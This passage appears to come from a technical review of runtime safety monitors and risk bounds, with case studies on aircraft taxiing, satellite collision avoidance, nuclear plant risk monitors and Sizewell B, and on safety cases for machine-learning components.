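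The arrangement helps only if the monitor and the fallback are easier to verify than the AI. Slides from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), raise the question of whether this is achievable. Checking that an aircraft is still on the runway can be simple if the aircraft has good satellite positioning, but checking that a neural network has read a camera image correctly may need another neural network.

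The system must also switch to the fallback early enough for it to succeed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) considers an aircraft taxiing by camera at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk. The hazard is drifting too far from the centreline, perhaps because the controller malfunctions or the markings are hard to see. If the aircraft points 5 degrees off course, it drifts sideways at 1.1 metres per second. If the monitor takes one second to respond and the fallback takes two more to straighten the aircraft, the total drift is about 2.2 metres, so a monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches the permitted limit is too late. For the same reason, a drift alarm that needs dozens of steps to build up evidence is too slow to trigger an emergency manoeuvre.

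### NASA's centreline tracker

He and Schumann, of NASA's Ames Research Center, apply the architecture to an uncrewed aircraft in a flight simulator. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft along the runway at a constant low speed.

One of the two trained networks was good overall but slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the line. The other was better on that side but made large errors far out on the opposite side. An analysis tool mapped where each network performed well by running the whole system from many starting positions, at about three minutes a run. Both networks steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors. A monitor that watched only the size of the network's error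 could therefore stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

The monitor takes its rules from the map. If the active network no longer meets its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other one would, and switches to it if so. The verified fallback takes over only if neither network meets its requirements. This keeps the aircraft moving more often, but both networks use the same camera, so switching between them doesn't help when the lens is dirty.

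Other designs add independent information. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that uses cameras on the nose and both wings to steer an aircraft just after touchdown. It covers one version that a human can override and one with no human. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the fault checks used in satellite navigation to a network that locates points on the runway in an image, so the system can reject a faulty output.

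### Graded responses and the way back

An autonomous system can try milder responses before coming to a full stop. When a thruster weakened on ReSonAte's simulated underwater vehicle, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. Software redistributed the work among the other thrusters, which lowered the estimate to 0.15 without the vehicle having to surface. The shuttle could similarly creep forward for a better view, wait for a longer gap, or call a remote operator.

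Returning to normal operation needs its own rule. If the shuttle's bound hovers around 5 in 100 million, a single threshold would make it start and stop repeatedly and confuse other drivers. The operator could instead require the bound to stay below half that level for ten seconds before the shuttle resumes. The monitor by He and Schumann enforces rules against switching back and forth, and can change controllers gradually to avoid jolting the aircraft.

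Vehicles that respond separately can also interfere with each other. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulated several spacecraft inspecting an object. They found cases where separate safety filters on each spacecraft failed to keep the group safe, but none where a central filter for the whole group failed.

### False alarms and the risk of stopping

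Suppose the shuttle's controller makes a dangerous error at 5 crossings in a million, and each error would cause a serious collision. A monitor catches 99% of these errors in time but also raises a false alarm at 1% of crossings. In a million crossings it raises about 5 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 2,000 is real. A fleet of 100 shuttles would have 200 false alarms a day and a real one about every ten days, so remote operators would soon learn to assume that every alarm is false.

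If every alarm makes the shuttle stop in the road, and 1 stop in 100,000 leads to a serious collision, the risks per crossing are:

| Source | Serious collisions per 100 million crossings |
|---|---|
| Errors the monitor misses | 5 |
| Stops after false alarms | 10 |
| Total | 15 |
| Accepted | 5 |

The monitor is still well worth having, since the risk without it would be 500 in 100 million. But false alarms now cause twice as many collisions as missed errors. To meet the limit, the engineer could allow a risk of 0.5 in 100 million for false alarms and 4.5 in 100 million for misses. The monitor would then have to catch 99.1% of errors and raise no more than one false alarm per 2,000 crossings, or one every ten days for each shuttle. Aviation's continuity limits serve a similar purpose.

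An easier solution is to use different thresholds in different places. At the kerb, a false alarm delays the shuttle by only a few seconds, so the monitor can be very sensitive. Halfway across, the shuttle should compare its options with each other as well as with the accepted risk. If the bound for driving on is 20 in 100 million and stopping carries a risk of 100 in 100 million, the shuttle should drive on, even though 20 in 100 million is above the accepted risk. The safety requirements for Collins Aerospace's aircraft demonstration likewise include minimising unnecessary stops on the runway.

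### Choosing among a thousand actions

A planner may compare 1,000 possible paths and take the fastest one whose risk bound is low enough. If each bound has a 1% chance of being wrong, an average of ten will be wrong, and a planner looking for the fastest path tends to choose one of those ten more often than it would by picking at random. Suppose the 900 fastest paths are all too dangerous, and a wrong bound makes a dangerous path look acceptable. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.99% chance that at least one of the 900 passes, in which case the shuttle will follow a dangerous path. The 1% error rate for each bound is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate for the path the planner chooses.

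If the errors all had one cause, such as a single unrepresentative data set, they might all occur together 1% of the time, and selection would do no extra harm. Engineers seldom know whether the errors share a cause. They can raise the confidence of each bound, as when picking the best of several controllers. For 1,000 candidates, that means 99.999% confidence instead of 99%, which takes only 2.5 times as many failure-free trials. But this method requires trials of every candidate, and there is no trial data for a path the planner has just generated.

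Some guarantees cover every candidate action at once because they depend on a single event that the choice doesn't affect. For a conformal region, that event is the other car staying inside the region, as long as its driver doesn't react to the chosen path. Wan and colleagues' checker depends on the true state lying in the calculated region, and the cautious Bayesian bound depends on the true theory being in the credible set.

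PAC-Bayes and the scenario approach also allow for selection, but of controllers or settings within the family the engineer specified. Neither an ordinary confidence level for each action nor a calibrated score such as ReSonAte's allows for selection. Banerjee and Raju's high-probability guarantee compares the learned controller with one alternative fixed in advance. They don't extend it to the best alternative picked in hindsight, which would need a further argument.

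A risk bound computed from a model of the system's motion covers all actions if the model is right for all of them. But if the model understates the risk of some unusual manoeuvre, a planner searching for fast paths is likely to find that manoeuvre. The engineer can limit the planner to manoeuvres that people have tested on the road, at some loss of speed. Alternatively, the engineer can count failures in trials that run the planner and its monitor together, so that the count reflects the planner's tendency to find manoeuvres whose risk is understated.

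## Risk computed in operation: spacecraft and nuclear plants

Satellite operators and nuclear plant staff already change their plans when a recalculated risk crosses a threshold. Satellite operators calculate the probability of a collision in a single upcoming encounter. Plant staff recalculate the yearly frequency of core damage whenever equipment goes out of service. Both figures are estimates, not upper limits, and for satellites this has led to a long dispute among statisticians.

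### From two orbits to a collision probability

The US military tracks objects larger than about 10 cm in low orbit and compares their predicted paths with those of working satellites, at least once a day. Most of the close approaches it finds are harmless, so the operator or a specialist team has to work out which ones are dangerous. The standard calculation, as Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, describe it, has four steps:

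1. From tracking data, the analyst predicts where each object will be at closest approach and how uncertain each position is.
2. The analyst subtracts one position from the other and combines the uncertainties, which gives a normal distribution for the separation.
3. The analyst ignores the direction in which the objects move relative to each other, since they will pass through every point along it. That leaves a flat plane.
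4. The collision probability is the share of the distribution that lies inside a circle in that plane, with a radius equal to the two objects' radii added together.

If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the objects, the result is approximately

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is the combined radius, d the predicted miss distance and σ the standard deviation of the separation in each direction.

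*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues) found that, across 76,225 NASA records, the region of uncertainty was often highly elongated and, in extreme cases, nearly a line. NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) warns that the usual methods can be inaccurate in a small fraction of encounters. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that NASA and the US Defense Department get different risk values for the same encounter because they use different data, and that neither value is wrong.

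### When to manoeuvre

In the August 2026 edition of its collision avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) recommends action when the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 for a single encounter. The manoeuvre should reduce that probability to at most about 3.2 in a million, the level below which further reduction does little more to lower the satellite's lifetime risk. The manoeuvre must not raise the collision probability of any other encounter above 1 in 10,000.

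The operator also has to choose when to act. An early manoeuvre can be small, but most alarming encounters turn out to be harmless once more tracking data arrive, so an operator who waits often doesn't need to manoeuvre.

NASA tells operators to check whether the data behind a collision probability are good enough before acting on it. If nobody has tracked an object recently, for example, a manoeuvre based on its predicted position could make a collision more likely. If the other object is a working satellite, the two operators should also agree which of them will move, since two separate manoeuvres could put the satellites on a collision course.

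### How worse data can lower the figure

Suppose two objects with a combined radius of 10 m have a predicted miss distance of 200 m. The collision probability depends on the uncertainty as follows:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Collision probability | Above 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 in a million | No |
| 141 m | 9 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 m | 5 in 100,000 | No |

At 50 m, the data are good enough to show that the objects will probably miss. As the uncertainty grows, the collision probability rises until σ equals the miss distance divided by √2, or 141 m. Beyond that, the distribution spreads out so much that less of it falls inside the 10 m circle. Specialists call this *probability dilution*. In this example, the probability is high enough to require a manoeuvre only if the uncertainty is between about 65 m and 690 m.

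If the position uncertainty is above 707 m, no tracking result could trigger a manoeuvre, because the formula would give a collision probability of less than 1 in 10,000 even if the best estimate were a direct hit.

The same formula gives the chance that the threshold would miss a real collision course. If the objects are heading for a direct hit, the chance that tracking errors keep the calculated probability below a threshold T is about 2Tσ²/R². With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a combined radius of 10 m, that chance is 8% at an uncertainty of 200 m and 50% at 500 m. Balch and colleagues did this calculation for the threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 that NASA's analysts then used for high-risk events. The analysts would recognise 91% of direct hits as high-risk when the uncertainty was 10 times the combined radius, 65% when it was 20 times, and none when it was above about 34 times.

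The shuttle's limit is so low that dilution could almost never let the shuttle cross. With a combined radius of 2.5 m, the probability of a predicted direct hit would fall below 5 in 100 million only if the other car's position were uncertain by about 8 kilometres. But dilution could still distort a choice between two routes. If a car is predicted to pass 10 m away, the calculated probability of a collision is 2.3% with an uncertainty of 7 m and 0.7% with an uncertainty of 20 m. A planner that chose the lower probability would choose the route where the car's position is less certain.

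### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution results from a general fault. Probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever probability the analyst doesn't give to "collision" goes to "no collision". Poor data should leave the analyst unsure of both, but the calculation makes the analyst confident that the satellite is safe. If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, that confidence is always at least 99.5%, even for two satellites about to collide.

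Their theorem covers nearly every method that turns data into a probability distribution over a fixed unknown quantity. Whatever the true value, there is some false statement to which the method will almost always assign a probability close to 1. The proof uses a region around the true value that is so small that the distribution almost always gives it very little probability. The statement "the value lies outside this region" is false, but it almost always gets a probability close to 1.

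Satellite operators have to ask about a region close to this kind, a 10 m circle in a cloud of uncertainty 1,000 m wide, though according to the paper nobody would normally ask about such a region. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, later proved that size is not the only cause of false confidence. Under a standard model, a false statement is prone to it if the statement places the unknown value outside a convex shape, such as a circle, and the true value is on the shape's edge. "No collision" is a statement of this kind. In one of his examples, the usual method always gave the false statement a probability above 60%.

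Balch and colleagues propose a rule based on the distance between two ellipsoids instead of a collision probability. The operator draws an ellipsoid around each object's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen confidence, and manoeuvres if the ellipsoids come within the objects' combined radius of each other. An ellipsoid of four standard deviations contains its object 99.9% of the time, so the operator would miss at most 0.23% of real collision courses. Worse data make the ellipsoids larger and the rule more cautious. The guarantee assumes that the stated uncertainties are correct. The paper declares that Balch has a commercial interest, because his company has developed its own algorithm for computing collision risk.

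### The reply and the rejoinder

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the usual calculation but reject the conclusion that probability distributions must be abandoned. They directly build a *confidence distribution* for the miss distance, which gives the confidence that the distance is below any given value. It is designed so that statements made with, for example, 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time.

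They simulated two satellites that only just collide, with a true distance of 1.99 and a combined radius of 2.00, and generated 100,000 sets of measurements at each noise level. As the noise increased, the usual method gave more and more confidence to a miss. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only 5% of cases, as it should. In one example with a measured distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the confidence distribution gave a collision 22% confidence, compared with about 5% for the usual method.

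Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) point out in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that the theorem also applies to confidence distributions, which are reliable only for one-sided questions, such as whether the distance is below some value. When the true distance was 2, the confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5. But they concede that a satellite operator needs to answer only the one-sided question.

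That concession settles most of the practical disagreement. The remaining dispute is over whether something that is reliable for only some questions should be called a distribution. *Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) goes further and treats dilution and false confidence as separate problems, since a confidence distribution eliminates dilution but is still subject to false confidence.

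The reply has a drawback, though, which the 200 m example shows. For a 10 m circle, the confidence in a collision is close to the chance that a direct hit would look like a miss of at least 200 m. That chance is 3 in 10,000 at an uncertainty of 50 m, 37% at 141 m and 98% at 1,000 m. The 98% means that the data do almost nothing to rule out a collision, not that one is likely. An operator who wanted to catch all but 1 in 10,000 direct hits would have to manoeuvre for every object predicted to pass within 4.3 standard deviations, which is 4.3 km when the uncertainty is 1,000 m.

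### NASA's operational answer

NASA's analysts knew about dilution and accepted it. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman recommend treating a low collision probability the same way whether or not poor data produced it. They assume that the objects will miss and ask for evidence to the contrary before moving a satellite, because a manoeuvre interrupts the mission and can itself go wrong.

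They tested the alternatives on about 11,000 past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. The table gives the number of encounters affected by dilution that would have called for action:

| Time before closest approach | Usual probability | Highest probability for any uncertainty | Ellipse overlap at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

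Hejduk and colleagues also argue that operators already accept far larger risks than that of an ambiguous encounter. The catalogue then held about 22,000 of the roughly 500,000 pieces of debris big enough to destroy a satellite, so about 95% of potential collisions were impossible to foresee. Balch and colleagues call this an "ill-advised tolerance to blind risk". They have a point, since an unavoidable risk, however large, doesn't justify ignoring a smaller one that operators can avoid.

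The number of manoeuvres is the better argument. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 means that an operator will make up to 10,000 manoeuvres to prevent one collision. If the calculated probabilities are right on average, acting on encounters at 5 in 100,000 would take 20,000 manoeuvres for each collision prevented, so declining to act on them is consistent with the threshold. But a satellite with 1,000 such encounters a year would still have a 5% chance of a collision that year, even though each encounter is below the threshold.

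It is uncertain whether the probabilities are right on average. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, explain that the standard formula assumes, before any tracking, that every miss distance and direction in the plane is equally likely. Nobody has shown that this assumption matches how often objects really pass at each distance, though it is a reasonable way to express ignorance. Using the uncertainties in three missions' records from 2021 to 2024, they also calculated that the 1 in 10,000 threshold would catch, one day ahead, 71% of direct hits for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. These figures cover tracked objects only.

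A test that caught 99.99% would need about eight times as many manoeuvres. Morris and colleagues note that a much looser version that missed 10% of direct hits would still catch more than the present threshold does. They suggest the extra manoeuvres could be worth making for large constellations that steer themselves.

### Risk monitors in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's risk model lists the events that could start an accident and the combinations of failures that would then damage the core. For each combination, engineers multiply the yearly frequency of the starting event by the probabilities of the failures, then add the results to get the core damage frequency. A *risk monitor* is software that repeats this calculation for the equipment currently available. If a pump is out for maintenance, the software sets its failure probability to 1.

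In an invented example, a plant loses grid power once in 50 years and has two emergency diesel generators. Each fails in 1 of 50 cases, independently of the other, and in half of the cases where both fail, nobody restores power in time to save the core. This combination contributes

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 4 in a million per year

With one diesel out for repair, one of the 1/50 factors becomes 1 and the contribution rises to 2 in 10,000 per year. If the plant's core damage frequency is normally 2 in 100,000 per year, it rises to about eleven times that.

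Control room staff and maintenance planners usually see the result as a colour. Green means that normal work controls are enough. Yellow calls for extra precautions, such as keeping people away from the remaining diesel generator, and orange typically needs a senior manager's approval and a contingency plan. Staff should not deliberately put the plant in a red configuration, and if a breakdown does so, they have to restore equipment promptly. Each plant sets its own boundaries, so a risk level that is yellow at one plant may be green at another.

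Since 2000, US regulations have required plants to assess and manage the increase in risk before they do maintenance. The industry guideline NUMARC 93-01, which the NRC endorses, gives these levels:

| Measure | Level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage probability added by the configuration | Below 1 in a million | Normal work controls |
| | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Measures to manage the risk |
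| | Above 1 in 100,000 | Not normally entered by choice |
| Core damage frequency during the configuration | Above 1 in 1,000 per year | Careful consideration before entering by choice |

Without the frequency limit, a very dangerous configuration could pass if it were brief enough. One that raised the risk by 1 in 100 per year would add only 1 in 100,000 over nine hours.

### How long a diesel may stay out of service

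A US plant's licence says how long important equipment may be out of service before the reactor has to shut down. For an emergency diesel, the traditional limit is 72 hours. Plants with NRC approval can instead calculate a *risk-informed completion time* under the industry guideline NEI 06-09. It allows an added core damage probability of 1 in 100,000, and a tenth of that for a large early release of radioactive material. For the diesel, the core damage budget gives

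(1 in 100,000) ÷ (2 in 10,000 per year) = 0.05 years, or about 18 days

The plant has to start managing the risk once the job is expected to use a tenth of the budget, which takes just under two days. The completion time can't exceed 30 days, however low the added risk.

Staff recalculate when something else breaks. Suppose a pump fails nine days into the diesel outage, and the added risk rises to 8 in 10,000 per year. The outage has already used about half the risk budget, and at the new rate the rest will last only 2.3 days.

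### What the calculation can leave out

The 18-day figure depends on what the model includes and omits. Many early risk models covered equipment failures but not fires, floods or earthquakes. If a fire could also disable the remaining diesel, and this added another 2 in 10,000 per year to the risk, the correct completion time would be nine days. Under NEI 06-09, plants must account for such hazards but can use a cautious allowance where they have no detailed model. Some plants, for example, add a fixed amount for earthquakes. Such an allowance is closer to a true bound than the rest of the calculation, which uses average failure rates.

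The model also has to be updated when the plant changes, for example when a new cable route runs past both diesels or an emergency procedure is revised. Until then, the monitor keeps producing precise figures from outdated information. If the diesels have aged and now fail in 1 of 25 cases, the real completion time is about half of what the monitor shows.

The starting assumption that failures are independent matters even more. If one diesel failed because of contaminated fuel, the other probably has the same fuel. So when equipment breaks down unexpectedly, rather than being taken out of service for planned maintenance, staff have to consider whether the cause is shared before they rely on the calculated time.

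### A budget that people can spend

During the 1990s, US plants moved much of their maintenance from refuelling shutdowns to periods when the reactor was running. This shortened the shutdowns and saved money, but it also meant taking safety equipment out of service while the reactor was at power. The NRC's concern about this led to the requirement to assess the risk first.

Maintenance at power has some safety advantages. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, and it may have fewer working systems to provide it. Crews working at power can also concentrate on one system at a time. But planners can come to treat a calculated limit as an allowance they are free to use. The diesel repair adds at most 1.6 in a million to the probability of core damage under a 72-hour limit, but it can add six times as much under an 18-day limit. Four jobs a year that each used the full budget would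 add 4 in 100,000, tripling the example plant's yearly risk even though every job stayed within its limit.

NEI 06-09 therefore has plants track the accumulated risk as well. This seems necessary but not sufficient, because to justify moving a job, the plant should also calculate the risk of doing it during a shutdown. A monitor that only covers operation at power can't calculate that risk.

### Why operators could rely on these figures

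Disasters have been far too rare for either industry to check its risk estimates by counting them, but both can check parts of the calculation. Radar shows within days whether an object was where it was predicted to be, and whether the stated uncertainty was about right. Nuclear plants pool their records of how often diesel generators and pumps fail to start. The calculation combines these parts using known orbital mechanics or, for plants, engineers' knowledge of which pump cools which system. A model of how drivers react to a self-driving shuttle has much less data and established theory to support it.

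People also have time to question the computed risk. NASA's analysts usually discover an encounter about a week ahead, receive new data three times a day and decide a day or two before closest approach. A nuclear plant has days to repair a diesel generator. In that time, somebody can order more tracking, call the other satellite's operator or notice that the model omits a fire. Both also have a well-understood fallback, a manoeuvre for the spacecraft and a shutdown for the reactor, although neither is free of risk.

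Operators of large satellite constellations are now giving up some of that time. NASA accepts manoeuvres that a satellite plans for itself, but wants operators to announce them early enough for screening, which can take up to 16 hours. The satellite should then keep to the announced plan unless safety requires a change, and people on the ground must be able to pause or cancel it. The shuttle could not work this way, because a fleet of 100 makes 20,000 crossings a day and has seconds to decide on each. People would have to review the model and the rule for using it beforehand.

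## Putting the bound into a safety case

Rushby describes a safety case as an *argument* that connects *evidence* to *claims*. The claims specify the losses to prevent and the tolerable rate of each. Engineers gather the evidence about the system and how they built it. A well-supported claim about one component can serve as evidence in the case for the whole system.

### The shuttle's argument

Suppose the operator has counted the controller's dangerous errors in supervised crossings, separately for clear weather and fog. At the kerb, the shuttle looks up the upper limit on the error rate for the current weather. It multiplies that by the upper limit on how often the emergency brake fails to correct such an error, and crosses only if the result is at most 4 in 100 million. The operator keeps the remaining 1 in 100 million of the accepted risk for anything that could make this calculation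 wrong.

The top claim is that serious collisions happen at no more than 5 in 100 million crossings. It has three branches:

| Branch | Claim | Support | Calculated or judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | One collision per million hours is acceptable | The regulator's published reasons | Judged |
| Limit | This equals 5 in 100 million per crossing | Logs showing 20 crossings an hour | Calculated |
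| Limit | Shares of 4 and 1 cover every cause | Hazard analysis and the union bound | Sum calculated, list of causes judged |
| Bound | In clear weather, the controller makes a dangerous error at no more than 4 crossings in a million | 925,000 supervised crossings without one, and the exact binomial bound | Calculated |
| Bound | The brake fails in no more than 1 in 100 of those errors | 370 staged errors without a failure, and the same bound | Calculated |
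| Bound | The trials were independent and resembled service | Records of dates, routes, weather and traffic | Judged |
| Operation | The monitor notices changed conditions in time | A proved false-alarm limit, and tests with deliberate faults | Alarm limit calculated, choice of faults judged |
| Operation | The fallback is safe | Trials of waiting, finishing a crossing and backing out | Failure rates calculated, list of situations judged |
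| Operation | The code computes the bound correctly | Proof, tests and independent review | Proof checked by machine, specification judged |

The limits for the controller and the brake each have 97.5% confidence, so by the union bound both hold with at least 95% confidence. If the operator had computed each at 95%, the guarantee for the pair would be only 90%. The operator has just 100,000 clean crossings in fog. After the brake is allowed for, the limit from these crossings is 37 in 100 million, so the shuttle waits in fog.

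Whether the reserved 1 in 100 million is enough depends heavily on how quickly the monitor notices a change. Suppose that once in 10 million crossings, a change on the road raises the collision risk to 4 in a million. If the monitor notices within 1,000 crossings, this adds 0.04 in 100 million to the average risk. If it takes 100,000 crossings, which is five days for a fleet of 100, it adds 4 in 100 million and exceeds the reserve. Tests can measure the delay, but the rate of once in 10 million is a matter of judgement.

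The code that computes the bound is small, so it is easier to verify. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, consider it plausible to be more than 90% sure that a program has no faults if it does something as simple as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few thoroughly checked lines. But a proof only shows that the code matches its specification. Rushby warns that engineers can prove anything from an inconsistent specification, and that wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failures in safety-critical systems. For example, if the specification tells the shuttle to use the clear-weather limit whenever its fog sensor sends no signal, code that has been proved correct will still use that limit when the sensor is broken.

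### Sizewell B's two protection systems

Sizewell B, the UK's only working pressurised water reactor, began generating in February 1995, according to the country's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025). Its protection system shuts the reactor down when a reading such as temperature or pressure passes a limit. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, explains why such a system must be extremely reliable. Many regulators want the total frequency of radioactive releases to be less than about one in a million years. Some faults, such as loss of feedwater to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. The protection system must therefore fail no more than about once in every 10 million times it is needed.

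Engineers couldn't justify a failure probability of 1 in 10 million for one system, so Sizewell B has two. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the plans were for a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers to cover the more likely ones. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives typical failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. Multiplying these gives the required 1 in 10 million.

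This multiplication, like the one for the shuttle's brake, is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell ‘B’ reactor protection system*, report that both systems met their reliability requirements. The allowance for common-cause failures within each system, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability that could be claimed. The overall case relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, so that a software fault could not affect both.

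*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a programme that ran changing inputs through a representative set of the equipment. Independent reviewers also analysed the code with a tool called MALPAS. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008) mentions this analysis as an example of using different checks from the supplier's. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) notes that extensive statistical testing of the primary system's software came after licensing. The licence therefore can't have depended on the results.

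The regulators relied on a wider argument, which Hunns and Wainwright (1992), in *Software-based protection for Sizewell B*, call a "special case procedure". According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. ONR's current guidance still has two "legs": evidence that the supplier specified, built and tested the system well, and a searching examination of the finished product by people independent of the supplier. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on these, with numerical evidence in support.

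### How many tests regulators expect

ONR considers a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 the lowest that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system. Demonstrating that figure at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Sizewell B's primary system would need about 4,600 to support its figure of 1 in 1,000.

Developers have sometimes wanted to run fewer tests. EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment for the protection system of the UK EPR, a later reactor design, and perhaps 50,000 on a simulator as research. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that the regulator still expected 50,000. If none of the 5,000 tests had failed, they would have supported a claim of only about 1 failure in 1,000. Welbourne reports about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns for two computer systems at Canada's Darlington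 plant, each claimed to fail about 1 time in 10,000. At 99% confidence, 10,000 tests without a failure support a claim of about 1 in 2,200, so other evidence had to support the rest of the claim.

ONR also requires each test to start with the system in the same state, so that one result can't affect another. This makes the statistics valid but hides some faults. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows after 65,535. If engineers reset the system before every test, the counter never gets that far, however many tests they run. Endurance runs or code analysis could find such a fault.

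By these standards, the shuttle's case would fail. Its controller needs a failure probability of 4 in a million, 25 times stricter than the best claim ONR would accept. At ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000, the controller and brake together would allow 1 collision in a million crossings, 20 times the accepted risk. The brake also contains software, and ONR says that showing two complex computer systems to be independent "remains an open question despite significant research". The operator could make a good argument for a stricter claim about the controller, because a fleet can make 925,000 crossings in weeks, while a reactor rarely needs its protection system. But that wouldn't show that the controller and brake are independent. A brake built from simple hardware would make the case for independence more convincing.

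### From operational profile to system claim

A reactor's protection system compares readings with limits, so engineers can say what it should do in each test. A learned component, such as the shuttle's car detector, has no such simple rule. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to estimate such a component's reliability and connect the result to a claim about the whole vehicle.

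A safety case can start with a target for the whole vehicle, such as being at least as safe as a human or a system without machine learning. The team then identifies how each of the vehicle's functions could deviate from its intended behaviour, and uses a fault tree to divide the target among the components. For a classifier, the resulting requirement is a limit on the probability of misclassifying a random input.

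That probability depends on the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The model has four steps:

1. It divides the possible inputs into cells small enough that everything in a cell should get the same label.
2. It estimates from operational data how often inputs fall in each cell.
3. It tests random variations of a known example in each cell to estimate the share that the classifier gets wrong.
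4. It multiplies each cell's frequency by its error share and adds up the results.

With invented figures and three very coarse cells, the shuttle's detector might look like this:

| Conditions | Share of images | Errors per million images | Contribution per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rain | 9% | 10 | 0.9 |
| Low sun | 1% | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 11.8 |

Low sun accounts for most of the errors, although it affects only 1 image in 100. If it actually affects 2 in 100, the total rises to almost 22, so an error in the profile matters as much as an error in the tests. The total is also an average over conditions, so a runtime bound should use the figure for the current conditions.

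Many earlier methods checked whether *any* small change to an image could fool a network. Dong and colleagues argue that a practical network will almost never pass that test for every input, and that measuring the share of changes that fool it is more useful wherever some risk is acceptable. This seems right for a safety case, although small variations of known images don't include an unfamiliar vehicle. With real images, there are also far too many cells to test them all. If the dangerous errors are in one cell out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 cells will miss it 99% of the time.

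Dong and colleagues applied the approach to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The simulated missions can show that the steps work together, but they can't confirm that a profile matches the real sea, because the simulator's designers choose how often each situation occurs. The physical vehicle tests this better, though only for the places where it drove. Dong and colleagues also intend their model as a source of the prior confidence in a car that conservative Bayesian inference needs before road tests begin.

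### What standards ask for

Current standards for learned components mostly require a safety argument and leave the numerical targets to the manufacturer. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and independent assessment but sets no acceptable accident rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. The shuttle's rate of brake activations would be one. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for an argument that the AI meets its safety requirements, control of the data used to train and test it, and monitoring after release.

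The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning comes closest to the bounds described here. The agency asks applicants to define the operational domain, quantify how well performance on the training data carries over to new data, and monitor whether inputs stay within the domain. The UN regulation on automated driving requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, have its safety management audited, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service. None of these documents treats a computed risk bound as sufficient by itself.

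Nuclear guidance is more specific about monitors. ONR gives only limited credit for software that detects hardware faults and rejects any claim that it catches 100% of them. The safety case also has to assume that an unrevealed fault remains until the next test that would find it. For the shuttle, a blinded camera has to be treated as blind since the last test that showed it was working.

### A certificate in two stages

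Natan Levy and Gadi Perl want regulators to set acceptable failure rates. In *Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, they object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe without saying what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. The gap is smaller for vehicles, since the EU already has an indicative figure for deaths per hour.

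In the first stage of their proposal, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of variation the system has to cope with, such as glare or a scratched lens. In the second, the developer uses a statistical tool to compute an upper bound on the failure rate. The system gets its certificate only if the bound is no higher than the authority's figure. The tool works as follows:

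1. It takes an image that the network classifies correctly and creates many random variations within the permitted range.
2. For each variation, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if not, tries to transform them so that they do.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the wrong answer's score would cross a failure threshold.
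5. It averages the results over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

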